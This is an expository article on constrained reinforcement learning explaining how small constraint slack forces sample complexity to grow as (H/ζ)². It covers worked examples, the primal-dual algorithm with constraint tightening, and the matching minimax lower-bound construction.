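# How constraint slack limits sample efficiency in constrained reinforcement learning: lower bounds and what they rule out

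## Constrained decision problems, slack, and two standards of constraint satisfaction

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep a second quantity within a limit. A delivery robot, for instance, should arrive quickly while keeping its expected number of near-collisions low, and a sensor network should transmit as much as it can on a fixed average power budget. Researchers have proved many guarantees about how much data such an agent needs. Most of these guarantees get worse as the constraint gets tighter, meaning that even the safest possible behaviour meets the limit by a smaller margin. For example, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) bounds both the reward its algorithm loses and the violation it accumulates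 by quantities proportional to 1/ζ, where ζ (zeta) is that margin, so halving the margin doubles both bounds.

Learning under a tight constraint may inherently require many samples, or the high sample requirements may come from loose proofs and wasteful algorithms. Liu and colleagues leave this question open for their setting, noting that their bounds are upper bounds and that nobody has a matching lower bound. If the requirement is inherent, a designer with a tight safety limit has to collect more data or accept a looser limit. Otherwise, a better algorithm or proof might remove the requirement.

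### The decision problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, work with the following version. There are S states and A actions. An agent that takes action a in state s collects a reward r(s,a) and a constraint reward c(s,a), both between 0 and 1, and then moves to a random next state with probabilities P(·|s,a). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, so each policy has two values:

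V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

V_c(π) = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The weights add up to H = 1/(1−γ), so both values lie between 0 and H. This H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter: γ = 0.99 gives H = 100. The agent's task is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≥ b,

for some fixed threshold b.

Here c measures something desirable, whose total the agent must keep above a floor b. A limit on a safety cost can be written in the same form. If each step carries a cost between 0 and 1 and the expected total discounted cost may not exceed L, setting c = 1 − cost and b = H − L gives an equivalent constraint. Because the constraint applies to an expectation, individual runs can violate the limit even when the policy satisfies it.

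### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a constrained one may not, as a two-state example in Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns a reward and a constraint reward of 0, or cross to the right, which earns a reward of 1 and a constraint reward of −1 (outside the 0-to-1 range). In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 for both. Let γ = 0, so that only the first step matters, let b = 0, and let the agent start in the left state with probability 3/4.

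Always crossing has reward 1 but constraint value −1/2, which breaks the constraint. Never crossing satisfies the constraint, with value 1/4, but its reward is only 1/4. An agent that crosses one time in three has constraint value exactly 0 and reward 1/2, twice that of the best permissible deterministic policy. The best crossing probability also depends on how often the agent starts on the left, whereas in an unconstrained problem some policy is best from every starting point. However, *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives from Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook that some optimal policy needs no more random actions than there are constraints.

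Proofs in this field also rely on the multiplier λ*, the reward lost per unit of tightening the constraint. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a shadow price. In the two-state example, λ* = 1 because raising b from 0 to 0.1 lowers the best attainable reward from 0.5 to 0.4.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that maximising V_r + λ*V_c as a single reward, without the constraint, recovers the correct optimal value if some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. However, it may not recover the correct policy. In the example, V_r + V_c equals 1/2 for every crossing probability, so the policy that always crosses and breaks the constraint scores the same as the optimal policy. Szepesvári points out that whenever the optimal policy has to randomise, the merged problem has infinitely many solutions, many of which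 are wrong for the original problem.

### Slack

The slack of a problem is the largest margin by which any policy satisfies the constraint:

ζ = max over π of V_c(π) − b.

Papers also call slack the Slater constant, Slater gap or Slater margin, after a condition in optimisation theory that requires it to be positive. Slack is the largest margin by which any policy satisfies the constraint, even a policy that ignores reward. The optimal policy's own margin is often zero because it uses up whatever room the constraint leaves. In the two-state example, the optimal policy sits exactly on the threshold, while the slack is 1/4, the margin of the policy that never crosses.

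Slack depends on the best achievable constraint value as well as the threshold, so a strict threshold can leave more slack than a lenient one. Take γ = 0.9, so H = 10, and let c = 1 on every step that a robot spends inside a safe zone. Suppose one robot works in a roomy warehouse and must reach a constraint value of 8, which means spending 80% of its discounted time in the zone. If the highest value any policy can reach there is 9.8, the slack is 1.8. A second robot works in a crowded warehouse and must reach only 2, or 20% of its discounted time. If crowding limits the highest achievable value to 2.05, the slack is 0.05, thirty-six times smaller than the first robot's.

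Raw slack also depends on the horizon length, which can mislead. A slack of 2 is 20% of the scale when H = 10 but only 0.2% when H = 1,000. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, make the corresponding point for fixed-length episodes, and divide costs and thresholds by that length before comparing margins across problems. The normalised slack ζ/H always lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.18 for the first robot and 0.005 for the second.

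### What the learner has, and what it must deliver

Papers usually assume that the agent knows r and c and has to learn P from samples. If it also knew P, it could solve the CMDP by linear programming and would have nothing to learn. Vaswani and colleagues note that assuming r and c are known loses little generality, because rewards are easier to learn than transitions.

The cleanest way to study the data requirement is to give the learner a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with a simulator doesn't have to find its way to rarely visited states, so the remaining difficulty is purely statistical. The simplest method draws N samples for each of the SA state-action pairs, treats the observed frequencies as the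 true probabilities, and solves the resulting problem. The sample complexity is the number of samples needed to return a good enough policy with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability.

A policy can be "good enough" in two senses, and the choice between them matters a great deal. V_r* denotes the best reward among policies that satisfy the constraint exactly, and π̂ denotes the policy the learner returns.

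- **Relaxed feasibility:** V_r(π̂) ≥ V_r* − ε and V_c(π̂) ≥ b − ε.
- **Strict feasibility:** V_r(π̂) ≥ V_r* − ε and V_c(π̂) ≥ b.

Both standards have the same reward condition, but the relaxed standard allows a constraint violation of up to ε, while the strict standard allows none. The permitted violation need not equal the permitted reward loss, and where the two differ, τ will denote the violation tolerance. Even the strict standard allows a probability δ that unlucky samples produce a policy that violates the constraint.

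In the two-state example with ε = 0.01, the relaxed standard allows any crossing probability between 0.320 and about 0.347. The strict standard lowers the upper limit to 1/3, which is the optimum. A learner that aims for the optimum can therefore err slightly in either direction under the relaxed standard, but under the strict standard it fails if it errs even slightly upward.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

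An upper bound on sample complexity guarantees that one algorithm succeeds on every problem in some class with at most a given number of samples. A factor of 1/ζ in an upper bound may reflect the difficulty of the problem, but it may also appear because the algorithm wastes data or because the proof adds up errors that never all occur together. Zuo and Stradi give a clear example of a loose proof. An earlier analysis of a safe-exploration algorithm had bounded its lost reward by a quantity that grows as 1/d² for small d, where d is the margin of a safe policy known at the start (never larger than ζ). They analysed the same algorithm again and got 1/d.

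A minimax lower bound applies to every algorithm. Chen and colleagues state the standard one for unconstrained problems with S states, A actions and horizon H. No algorithm can reliably find a policy within ε of the best on every such problem unless its total number of samples exceeds the order of SA·H³/ε², ignoring logarithms. Only a result of this kind can show that a dependence is unavoidable, rather than the product of a weak algorithm or a loose proof.

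To prove something about all possible algorithms, researchers usually construct problems that produce almost the same data but require different answers. Chen and colleagues start with a small case in which the learner only has to estimate a value. Each of two problems has two states and a single action. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process stays there with probability p. Otherwise it moves to the second state, where the reward is 0 forever. The value of starting in the first state is 1/(1−γp).

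Suppose γ = 0.99 and the required accuracy is ε = 1. Their construction then sets p to about 0.99663 in one problem and 0.99700 in the other, which makes the values about 75.0 and 77.1. The values differ by more than 2, so an estimate within 1 of the true value would identify the problem. If the learner draws 3,000 samples from the first state, it should expect about ten drops in one problem and nine in the other, but the count varies by about three by chance, so the samples barely distinguish the two problems. Chen and colleagues prove that with this many samples or fewer, every estimator is off by more than ε in at least one of the two problems with probability above 0.1.

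The same calculation gives the general rate. Telling apart two staying probabilities that differ by α takes on the order of (1−p)/α² samples. In this construction 1−p is of order 1/H and α is of order ε/H², so this takes on the order of H³/ε² samples. For the full result, Chen and colleagues build a family of problems in which one slightly better action can be in any of (S−1)(A−1) places, which gives the factor SA.

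A lower bound of this sort is a worst-case statement, and a few hard problems are enough to prove one. A lower bound for the class of all constrained problems with slack ζ that grows as ζ shrinks would establish that *some* problems with that slack require many samples, though others might need few.

### The unconstrained benchmark

For learning without constraints the upper and lower bounds meet, and this gives a yardstick for everything that follows:

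SA·H³/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, first obtained this rate, for estimating the value of each action in each state. Later work extended it to finding a policy and to larger values of ε. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, have since determined the logarithmic factor for learners that fix in advance how many samples to draw from each state and action. These learners need SA·H³·log(SA/δ)/ε² samples, up to a constant factor, over essentially the whole range of ε. Zurek and Chen also report gaps in the proof of a much-cited 2013 lower bound and supply a new proof for this non-adaptive case. For learners that choose their samples as they go, the lower bound they list has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ), so the gaps in the 2013 proof do not put the benchmark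 itself in doubt.

With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1 (one per cent of the largest possible return), the formula gives a hundred million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies this number by four, and doubling H at the same ε multiplies it by eight.

Constrained learning cannot beat this benchmark in the worst case. When b = 0, every policy satisfies the constraint, so the ordinary problem is a special case of the constrained one. According to Vaswani and colleagues, all lower bounds for constrained problems with a generative model came from degenerate cases like this before their paper. They proved that the relaxed standard requires no more samples than the benchmark, up to logarithmic factors, while the strict standard can require (H/ζ)² times as many.

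## Why small slack magnifies estimation error

The smaller the slack ζ, the more reward a learner can lose by correcting for an error in its estimate of a policy's constraint value. The loss can be up to about H/ζ times the error. To keep it within ε, the learner therefore has to estimate constraint values to within about εζ/H. The factor (H/ζ)² arises because making an estimate k times more accurate takes k² times as many samples.

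### An example with two actions

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single choice between two actions. Action 1 has reward H and constraint value b − ζ, so it breaks the constraint by ζ. Action 2 has reward 0 and constraint value b + ζ. Always playing action 2 gives the largest possible margin, so the slack is ζ. The best policy plays each action half the time, which puts the constraint value at b and earns H/2.

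Now suppose the learner knows everything except the constraint value of action 2, which it underestimates by ε′. If it plays action 2 with probability p, its estimates show the constraint as satisfied when

p(b + ζ − ε′) + (1 − p)(b − ζ) ≥ b,

which means p ≥ ζ/(2ζ − ε′), or approximately 1/2 + ε′/(4ζ). The learner plays the safe action slightly too often, and loses about Hε′/(4ζ) in reward.

The slack appears in the denominator because the two actions' constraint values differ by only 2ζ. When ζ is small, moving probability from one action to the other barely changes the constraint value, so the learner has to move a lot of probability to make up a small apparent shortfall. The reward lost per unit of probability moved does not depend on ζ.

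Take H = 1 and ε = 0.05. With slack ζ = 0.1, the learner can tolerate an error of about 0.02 in the constraint value. The error of an average over n samples shrinks like 1/√n, so reaching that accuracy takes about 1/0.02² = 2,500 samples. With ζ = 0.01, the tolerable error falls to 0.002, and reaching it takes about 250,000 samples. By the same rule, estimating a reward to within 0.05 takes about 400 samples regardless of the slack.

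If the learner overestimates action 2 instead, it plays that action too rarely and breaks the constraint. With ζ = 0.1 and an overestimate of 0.02, it plays action 2 about 45% of the time, and the true constraint value falls short of b by about 0.009. Only the relaxed standard, with ε = 0.05, permits this shortfall. Under the strict standard, the learner has to subtract a safety margin of 0.02 from its estimate before choosing p, because it doesn't know which way the estimate is wrong. If the estimate was already 0.02 too low, the subtraction makes it 0.04 too low and roughly doubles the reward loss. Bringing the loss back to 0.05 requires halving the error, which takes four times as many samples. The dependence on ζ stays the same.

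### How large the multiplier can be

The multiplier λ* explains the loss in the example, and the explanation extends to every CMDP. Moving probability q from action 1 to action 2 raises the constraint value by 2ζq and lowers the reward by Hq, so λ*, the reward lost per unit of constraint value gained, is H/(2ζ). An estimation error of ε′ for an action that the learner plays half the time creates an apparent shortfall of ε′/2, and multiplying that by λ* gives the same loss as before, Hε′/(4ζ).

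In general λ* is at most H/ζ. Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, prove this in a few lines. They start from the Lagrangian, which combines reward and constraint into one quantity:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(V_c(π) − b).

Let π_c be the safest policy, the one with the largest constraint value. Then

1. V_r* = max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)
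2. = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ)
3. = max over π of L(π, λ*)
4. ≥ L(π_c, λ*)
5. = V_r(π_c) + λ*ζ.

Line 1 restates the constrained problem. If π breaks the constraint, V_c(π) − b is negative, and a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes, so the maximum never picks such a policy. If π satisfies the constraint, the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward remains. Line 2 swaps the maximum and the minimum. This is legitimate because both values are linear in the discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, which turns the problem into a linear programme. Line 3 defines λ* as the minimising multiplier. Line 4 holds because a maximum over all policies is at least the value at any one of them, and line 5 because the safest policy's margin is the slack. Rearranging gives

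λ* ≤ (V_r* − V_r(π_c))/ζ ≤ H/ζ,

where the last step uses the fact that rewards lie between 0 and H.

There is also a more intuitive way to derive the bound λ* ≤ H/ζ. Vaswani and colleagues show that tightening the constraint by any amount x lowers the best attainable reward by at least λ*x. Tightening it by the whole slack ζ leaves only the safest policies. Since the reward always lies between 0 and H, it can fall by at most H, so λ*ζ ≤ H.

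The first form of the bound can be exact. In the two-action example, V_r* = H/2 and the safest policy earns no reward, so the bound is H/(2ζ), which is the true multiplier. In the earlier two-state example, it gives the true value of (1/2 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 1, while the cruder bound H/ζ gives 4. The difference matters because a problem with very little slack can still have a small multiplier if its safest policy earns nearly as much reward as its best one.

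*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* uses this bound to limit the multiplier's search range to 2H/ζ. Its version holds for any policy that meets the constraint with room to spare, with that policy's margin in place of ζ. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves a similar bound and calls the requirement of positive slack mild, on the grounds that practitioners usually know such a policy. This is a fair defence of assuming ζ > 0, but it helps less when ζ is tiny, because the bound divides by ζ.

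### An algorithm for strict feasibility

Vaswani and colleagues turn these ideas into an algorithm that meets the strict standard with high probability. It has five steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from N simulator samples per state-action pair.
2. Add a small random bonus to every reward.
3. Tighten the constraint from b to b + Δ, with Δ of order εζ/H.
4. Solve the estimated, tightened problem by primal-dual updates.
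5. Return a mixture of the policies that step 4 produced.

The primal-dual algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier λ. For the current λ, it finds the best policy for the single reward r + λc in the estimated model, an unconstrained problem that any standard planner can solve. It then compares that policy's estimated constraint value with b + Δ. It raises λ if the value is too low, which gives the constraint reward more weight in the next round, and lowers λ if the value is higher than necessary. The algorithm rounds λ to a fine grid and keeps it between 0 and a cap of order H/ζ. The multiplier bound guarantees that this cap is high enough.

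In the two-action example, the multiplier λ starts at 0, so the first policy always plays action 1. This violates the constraint, so λ rises until it passes H/(2ζ). Action 2 then has the higher combined reward, and the next policy always plays it, which lowers λ again. The multiplier keeps hovering around H/(2ζ) while the policies switch between the two extremes. The average of these policies is close to optimal because it plays action 2 slightly more than half the time, although no individual policy is close to optimal.

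An agent uses the mixture by picking one of the stored policies at random and following it. The guarantee V_c(π̂) ≥ b therefore averages over this choice as well as over the randomness of individual runs. In the example, almost half the choices give a policy that breaks the constraint by ζ every time. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider this undesirable for safety-critical uses in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, because the policy an agent follows may violate the constraint significantly. Storing every intermediate policy also takes a lot of memory.

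Their alternative returns a single randomised policy. It adds a bonus for randomness to the objective, which gives each multiplier a unique best policy and stops the policy from jumping between extremes. On a two-action constrained problem they constructed, an earlier primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs settled with no reward loss and no violation. However, their theorems only bound the final policy's violation to order ε, which meets the relaxed standard. A user who wanted strict feasibility would also have to tighten the constraint.

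### What the tightening costs

The size of Δ has to balance safety against reward. Suppose the samples are good enough that the estimated constraint values of the returned mixture and of the true optimal policy π* are both within Δ of their true values, with a small margin left for the solver's error.

Safety follows at once. The mixture's estimated constraint value is about b + Δ or more, so its true value is at least b.

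The reward takes more work, because π* may not satisfy the tightened constraint in the estimated model. Its true constraint value is at least b, so its estimated value is at least b − Δ, which can be as much as 2Δ below the limit that the algorithm enforces. Let π̃ be the best policy in the estimated model under the looser limit b − Δ. This policy does at least as well there as π*, since π* satisfies the looser limit too. What remains is to compare π̃ with the best policy under b + Δ. Writing V̂ for values in the estimated model and λ* for the multiplier of the tightened problem, Vaswani and colleagues evaluate the Lagrangian at π̃:

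best reward under b + Δ ≥ V̂_r(π̃) + λ*(V̂_c(π̃) − b − Δ) ≥ V̂_r(π̃) − 2Δλ*.

So the loss from tightening the limit is at most 2Δλ*. One Δ accounts for the stricter limit, and the other for the chance that the samples make π* look less safe than it is. The subtraction in the two-action example doubled the loss for the same reason.

This λ* belongs to the estimated problem, whose slack may be smaller than ζ. The tightening reduces the slack by Δ, and estimation error may reduce it further. If the total reduction is at most ζ/2, the multiplier is at most about 2H/ζ, and the loss is at most about 4ΔH/ζ. If half of the allowed reward loss ε is reserved for this, this bound must satisfy 4ΔH/ζ ≤ ε/2, or Δ ≤ εζ/(8H).

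The constraint estimates must be accurate to within Δ, or the tightening wouldn't guarantee safety. A larger Δ would make safety easier to guarantee but lose too much reward, so the estimates need an accuracy of order εζ/H. The other sources of reward loss are the solver's error, the random bonuses, and errors in the two policies' estimated rewards. None of these is multiplied by H/ζ, so an accuracy of order ε is enough for them.

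### From accuracy to samples

With N samples per state-action pair, the estimated value of a policy is off by roughly √(H³/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting this equal to εζ/H gives

N ≈ H³ · (H/(εζ))² = H⁵/(ε²ζ²),

and a total of SA·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) samples. An earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues already had the 1/ζ², but Vaswani and colleagues calculate that on the same scale of values it needed a further factor of H.

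The two warehouse robots from earlier show how much the slack matters. With the same 100 states, 10 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1 as in the benchmark calculation, the formulas give:

| Problem | Slack ζ | Accuracy needed | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 0.1 | 100 million |
| Roomy warehouse | 1.8 | 0.018 | 3.1 billion |
| Crowded warehouse | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 4 trillion |

In the crowded warehouse, the learner may be off by 0.1 in reward, but it must estimate the constraint value to within 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 10. These are upper bounds, so a particular crowded warehouse might need far fewer samples.

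The estimate √(H³/N) needs further justification because standard statistical bounds apply to a policy chosen before the data are seen. The algorithm picks its policies because they look good on the data, so they may look better than they are. One remedy is to estimate the whole table of transition probabilities accurately, but the known analysis of that approach adds a factor of S. Vaswani and colleagues avoid this factor with the random bonuses and the grid. The bonuses make it very likely that each state has one clearly best action, so a slight change in the estimated model leaves the best policy unchanged. The grid limits how many multipliers can occur. Together they let the proof cover every policy the algorithm might produce and add only a logarithmic factor.

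In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) later reached the same total with a learner that estimates values directly instead of building a table of transition probabilities. In their general theorem, if the planning and evaluation routines are accurate to within f, tightening the constraint by 4f guarantees safety and reduces reward by at most 16f·H/ζ. The magnification by H/ζ therefore doesn't depend on how the learner represents what it has learned. Their result for finite state spaces requires ε to be no larger than 1/H², whereas the original result allows any ε up to H.

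Both the tightening and the cap on the multiplier depend on ζ, which the learner may not know. Vaswani and colleagues show that the learner can estimate it with relatively few samples. The learner ignores the reward r and looks for the largest constraint value it can reach. It repeats this with more samples, halving the target error each time, until the estimated margin above b is at least nine times the current error. This gives ζ to within 20% with about H³/ζ² samples per state-action pair. The main algorithm uses (H/ε)² times as many, so estimating ζ adds little to the total.

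### Samples and computation

The algorithm also needs on the order of H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²) primal-dual iterations, so the iteration count grows even faster than the sample count as the slack ζ shrinks. Reducing ζ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the samples by 100 but the iterations by 10,000. The ζ⁴ arises because the iteration count grows with the square of the multiplier's range, which is of order H/ζ, and with the inverse square of the solver's required accuracy, which is of order εζ/H, and each contributes a factor of 1/ζ².

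These iterations take computing time but no new data, because the algorithm draws all its samples before the primal-dual updates begin and uses the same estimated model in every iteration. The cap on the multiplier and the spacing of the grid affect the required number of samples only through logarithmic factors. Liu, Yang and Vaswani also reuse one set of samples in every iteration when the state space is finite.

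A different solver can need far fewer iterations. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a cutting-plane method to find the multiplier, discarding part of the remaining range at each step, as bisection does. The slack appears only inside logarithms in its iteration count. The paper also lists counts for two other solvers, which grow as 1/√ζ and 1/ζ. These counts aren't directly comparable with H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²), because all three solvers allow violations of up to ε. The cutting-plane analysis also assumes that policy values are exact and that the starting state's influence fades quickly, and Lu and colleagues note that its fast rate holds only for very small ε. Even so, the spread from logarithmic to fourth-power dependence on the slack shows that the iteration count depends heavily on the solver.

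This distinction is easy to miss when an algorithm collects new data in every iteration. Gladin and colleagues estimate sample requirements by multiplying the number of iterations by the number of samples per round of policy evaluation, and they warn that such totals greatly overstate the number needed in practice. Under that accounting, a solver whose iteration count grows as 1/ζ adds a factor of 1/ζ to the sample bound, even if the learning problem doesn't require it. Samples can't always be reused, though. For problems with very large state spaces, Liu, Yang and Vaswani considered a sharper method that chooses where to sample according to the current reward r + λc. Since λ changes in every iteration, the method would need new samples each time, which they concluded would increase the total.

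The 1/ζ² in the number of samples comes from estimation error rather than from the solver. Even with an exact, instantaneous solver, the learner would still have to tighten the constraint by enough to cover its estimation error, and would still lose up to 2Δλ* in reward. The lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues prove alongside their algorithm shows that, in the worst case, learners that don't work by estimating and tightening can't avoid that loss either.

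## The lower bound for strict feasibility

Vaswani and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the strict standard on every problem needs, on some problems, at least on the order of

SA · log(1/δ) · H⁵/(ε²ζ²)

simulator samples. This agrees with their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a family of problems that have the same rewards, the same layout and the same slack, and that differ in a single transition probability. The difference is so small that a learner without a constraint could ignore it.

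### What the theorem states

An algorithm is sound if it meets the strict standard with probability at least 1 − δ on every CMDP. By the theorem, there are constants γ₀, ε₀ and δ₀ such that, whenever γ₀ < γ < 1, ε < ε₀ and δ < δ₀, every sound algorithm needs at least the number of samples given above, up to a constant factor, on some problem with slack ζ.

The conditions on γ, ε and δ are mild. The condition on γ requires H to exceed log S, which is about 7 for a thousand states. The construction also needs ε to be below a fixed fraction of H and δ to be below a small constant such as 0.05.

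The order of "every algorithm" and "there is a problem" matters because an algorithm with the answer to one problem written into it solves that problem without any samples. Such an algorithm isn't sound, since it gives the same answer to other problems, where that answer may be wrong. The theorem therefore limits what an algorithm can guarantee across all problems with slack ζ, and some of those problems may still be easy.

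### Building the hard problems

Vaswani and colleagues adapted their four-part construction from one that Feng, Yin and Yang (2019) used for unconstrained problems in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*.

The agent starts at the root of a binary routing tree and chooses left or right at each branching. These moves always succeed and earn no reward. The tree leads to S + 1 copies of a small component called a gadget, numbered from 0 to S, with exactly one path to each copy. With S = 1,023, every path takes 11 steps. At γ = 0.99, discounting over 11 steps reduces all later rewards by about a tenth. The condition on γ is needed because, if H were much smaller than log S, discounting would remove most of the reward before the agent reached a gadget.

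On entering a gadget, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads to a state that the agent never leaves, where it earns no reward but collects a constraint reward at every step. The size of this constraint reward offsets the discount along the path, so its discounted total from the start is exactly b + ζ. No policy has a higher constraint value, so the slack is ζ.

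The risky action leads to a loop state, which has A actions in every gadget except gadget 0, where it has one. Every step in the loop state earns a reward of 1 and a constraint reward of u. After each step, the agent stays there with a probability q that depends on the gadget and the action. Otherwise it moves to a dead end, where both rewards are 0 forever. The loop has a reward value of 1/(1−γq), as in the two-state estimation problem described earlier.

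**The probabilities of staying.** There are three possible values, q₀ < q₁ < q₂. The lowest, q₀, makes the loop's reward value a fixed fraction of H. The other two exceed it by amounts of order ε′/H², where

ε′ = εζ/H.

In the null problem M₀, the action in gadget 0 has probability q₁ and every other loop action has probability q₀. For each of the SA loop actions in gadgets 1 to S, there is an alternative problem M(i,a), identical to M₀ except that action a in gadget i has probability q₂. The family therefore has SA + 1 problems. Each has about 6S states, which affects the bound only by a constant factor.

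The last parameter is u, which Vaswani and colleagues set so that a loop with probability q₀ has constraint value b − x, where b is the threshold and x is of the same order as ζ. A higher probability of staying adds an amount of order ε′ to the constraint value, provided b is a sizeable fraction of H. Even the best loop stays below b, so always taking the risky action breaks the constraint. Always taking the safe action earns no reward, so a good policy has to mix the two.

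### The family in numbers

This example uses γ = 0.99, so H = 100, with ζ = 1 and ε = 1, and ignores the discount along the path. With threshold b = 41 and u = 0.8, the safe action has reward value 0 and constraint value 42. The table below compares the three kinds of loop, and its last two columns describe the best policy that mixes each loop with the safe action.

| Loop | Probability of staying | Reward value | Constraint value | Share of risky choices | Reward of the mixture |
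|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (q₀) | 0.98990 | 50.0 | 40.00 | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| Gadget 0 (q₁) | 0.98998 | 50.2 | 40.16 | 54.3% | 27.3 |
| Special action (q₂) | 0.99006 | 50.4 | 40.32 | 59.5% | 30.0 |

Without the constraint, the agent would always take the risky action, and a learner could pick any loop without sampling, because the three reward values lie within 0.4 of each other and the permitted error is 1. With the constraint, the best mixtures earn 25.0, 27.3 and 30.0. The special loop earns more mainly because it breaks the constraint by slightly less, so the agent can enter it more often.

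A learner that settles for gadget 0 when there is a special action loses 2.7 in reward. If it instead mistakes an ordinary action for a special one and takes the risky option 59.5% of the time, the constraint value falls to 40.81, which is 0.19 too low. Using the suspected action only half the time always satisfies the constraint, but it earns 25.0 if the action is ordinary and 25.2 if it is special, both more than 1 below the optimum.

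### From a small constraint difference to a large reward difference

The same effect appears in general. Suppose a loop has reward value v and constraint value b − x + e. By the same reasoning as in the earlier two-action example, a policy that mixes this loop with the safe action can enter it with probability at most ζ/(ζ + x − e). The most it can earn is therefore

vζ/(ζ + x − e).

If x = ζ and e is small, this is approximately v/2 + ve/(4ζ). Since v is of order H, a difference of e in the constraint value changes the best reward by order He/ζ, the same magnification as before. Setting e to a suitable multiple of ε′ = εζ/H makes the reward difference a multiple of ε. The loop's reward also changes, but only by order ε′, which is far less than ε when the slack is small.

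Some policies split their risky choices among several gadgets. The most that such a policy can earn is no higher than the corresponding average of what the individual loops allow. If half of its risky choices go to an inferior loop, it therefore loses at least half of the reward gap between the two loops. Choosing the constants so that the gaps between neighbouring loops exceed 2ε has two consequences:

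- On M₀, every policy that meets the strict standard sends more than half of its risky choices through gadget 0.
- On M(i,a), every policy that meets the strict standard sends less than half of them through gadget 0.

In the numerical example, a policy that splits its risky choices equally between gadget 0 and the rest loses at least 1.2 on M₀ and at least 1.4 on M(i,a), so it fails on both.

The printed proof uses a different threshold at this step, which is slightly too strict. It requires the policy to take the risky action in gadget 0 almost as often as the optimal policy for M₀ does, but a policy can be within ε of the optimum without doing so. In the example, a policy that sent a fifth of its risky choices to ordinary loops would lose only about 0.5 in reward but would miss the threshold. Using "at least half" instead fixes the step and leaves the rate unchanged.

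### Why the learner must examine every action

The remaining argument has five steps:

1. A policy's share of risky choices in gadget 0 is the same in all the problems, because nothing random happens before the agent enters a loop. The statement "the returned policy sends at least half of its risky choices through gadget 0" therefore has the same meaning on M₀ and on M(i,a). Call such a policy a gadget-0 policy.
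2. A sound algorithm returns a gadget-0 policy with probability at least 1 − δ on M₀, but with probability at most δ on M(i,a).
3. The two problems differ only in what happens after action a in the loop of gadget i. Only samples of that action can make the algorithm behave differently on them.
4. The algorithm must therefore draw enough samples of that action to tell q₀ from q₂.
5. This holds for each of the SA possible special actions. On M₀, the algorithm has to rule them all out before it can safely return a gadget-0 policy, so the requirements add up.

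The last step relies on gadget 0, which gives M₀ a distinct right answer that is wrong for every alternative. Without this gadget, all the loops in M₀ would be equally good, and an algorithm could return a policy for any of them. The proof also shows that every sound algorithm needs many samples on average to solve M₀.

### How many samples each action takes

Vaswani and colleagues count the samples by comparing how likely the same data are under the two problems. Suppose the algorithm has sampled the action in question N times, and the agent stayed in the loop k times. All other samples are equally likely under both problems, so the likelihood ratio of M(i,a) to M₀ is

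(q₂/q₀)ᵏ · ((1 − q₂)/(1 − q₀))ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose the algorithm draws fewer than t = C·H³·log(1/δ)/ε′² samples of this action on average on M₀, for a suitably small constant C. Then, with probability at least 4/5, it draws at most 10t samples and the number of stays is within about 4.5 standard deviations of its expected value. When both hold, the data are at least 4δ times as likely on M(i,a) as on M₀.

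On M₀, the algorithm returns a gadget-0 policy with probability at least 1 − δ, and it does so from data of this typical kind with probability at least 4/5 − δ. The same data would lead it to return a gadget-0 policy on M(i,a), where they arise with probability at least 4δ(4/5 − δ). This is at least 3δ when δ ≤ 0.05, but a sound algorithm may return such a policy on M(i,a) with probability at most δ. The contradiction shows that the algorithm must draw at least t samples of the action on average.

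The power of H can be checked in another way, by calculating how much information each sample carries. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which a sample raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true problem. For two probabilities p and q, a standard inequality that Zurek and Chen use in their own lower bounds limits the divergence to

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)).

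Here the two probabilities differ by an amount of order ε′/H², and the probability of leaving the loop is of order 1/H. Each sample therefore provides at most on the order of (ε′/H²)² · H = ε′²/H³ units of information. To behave differently on the two problems with error probability δ, an algorithm needs about log(1/δ) units in total. This requires about H³·log(1/δ)/ε′² samples, which agrees with the likelihood argument.

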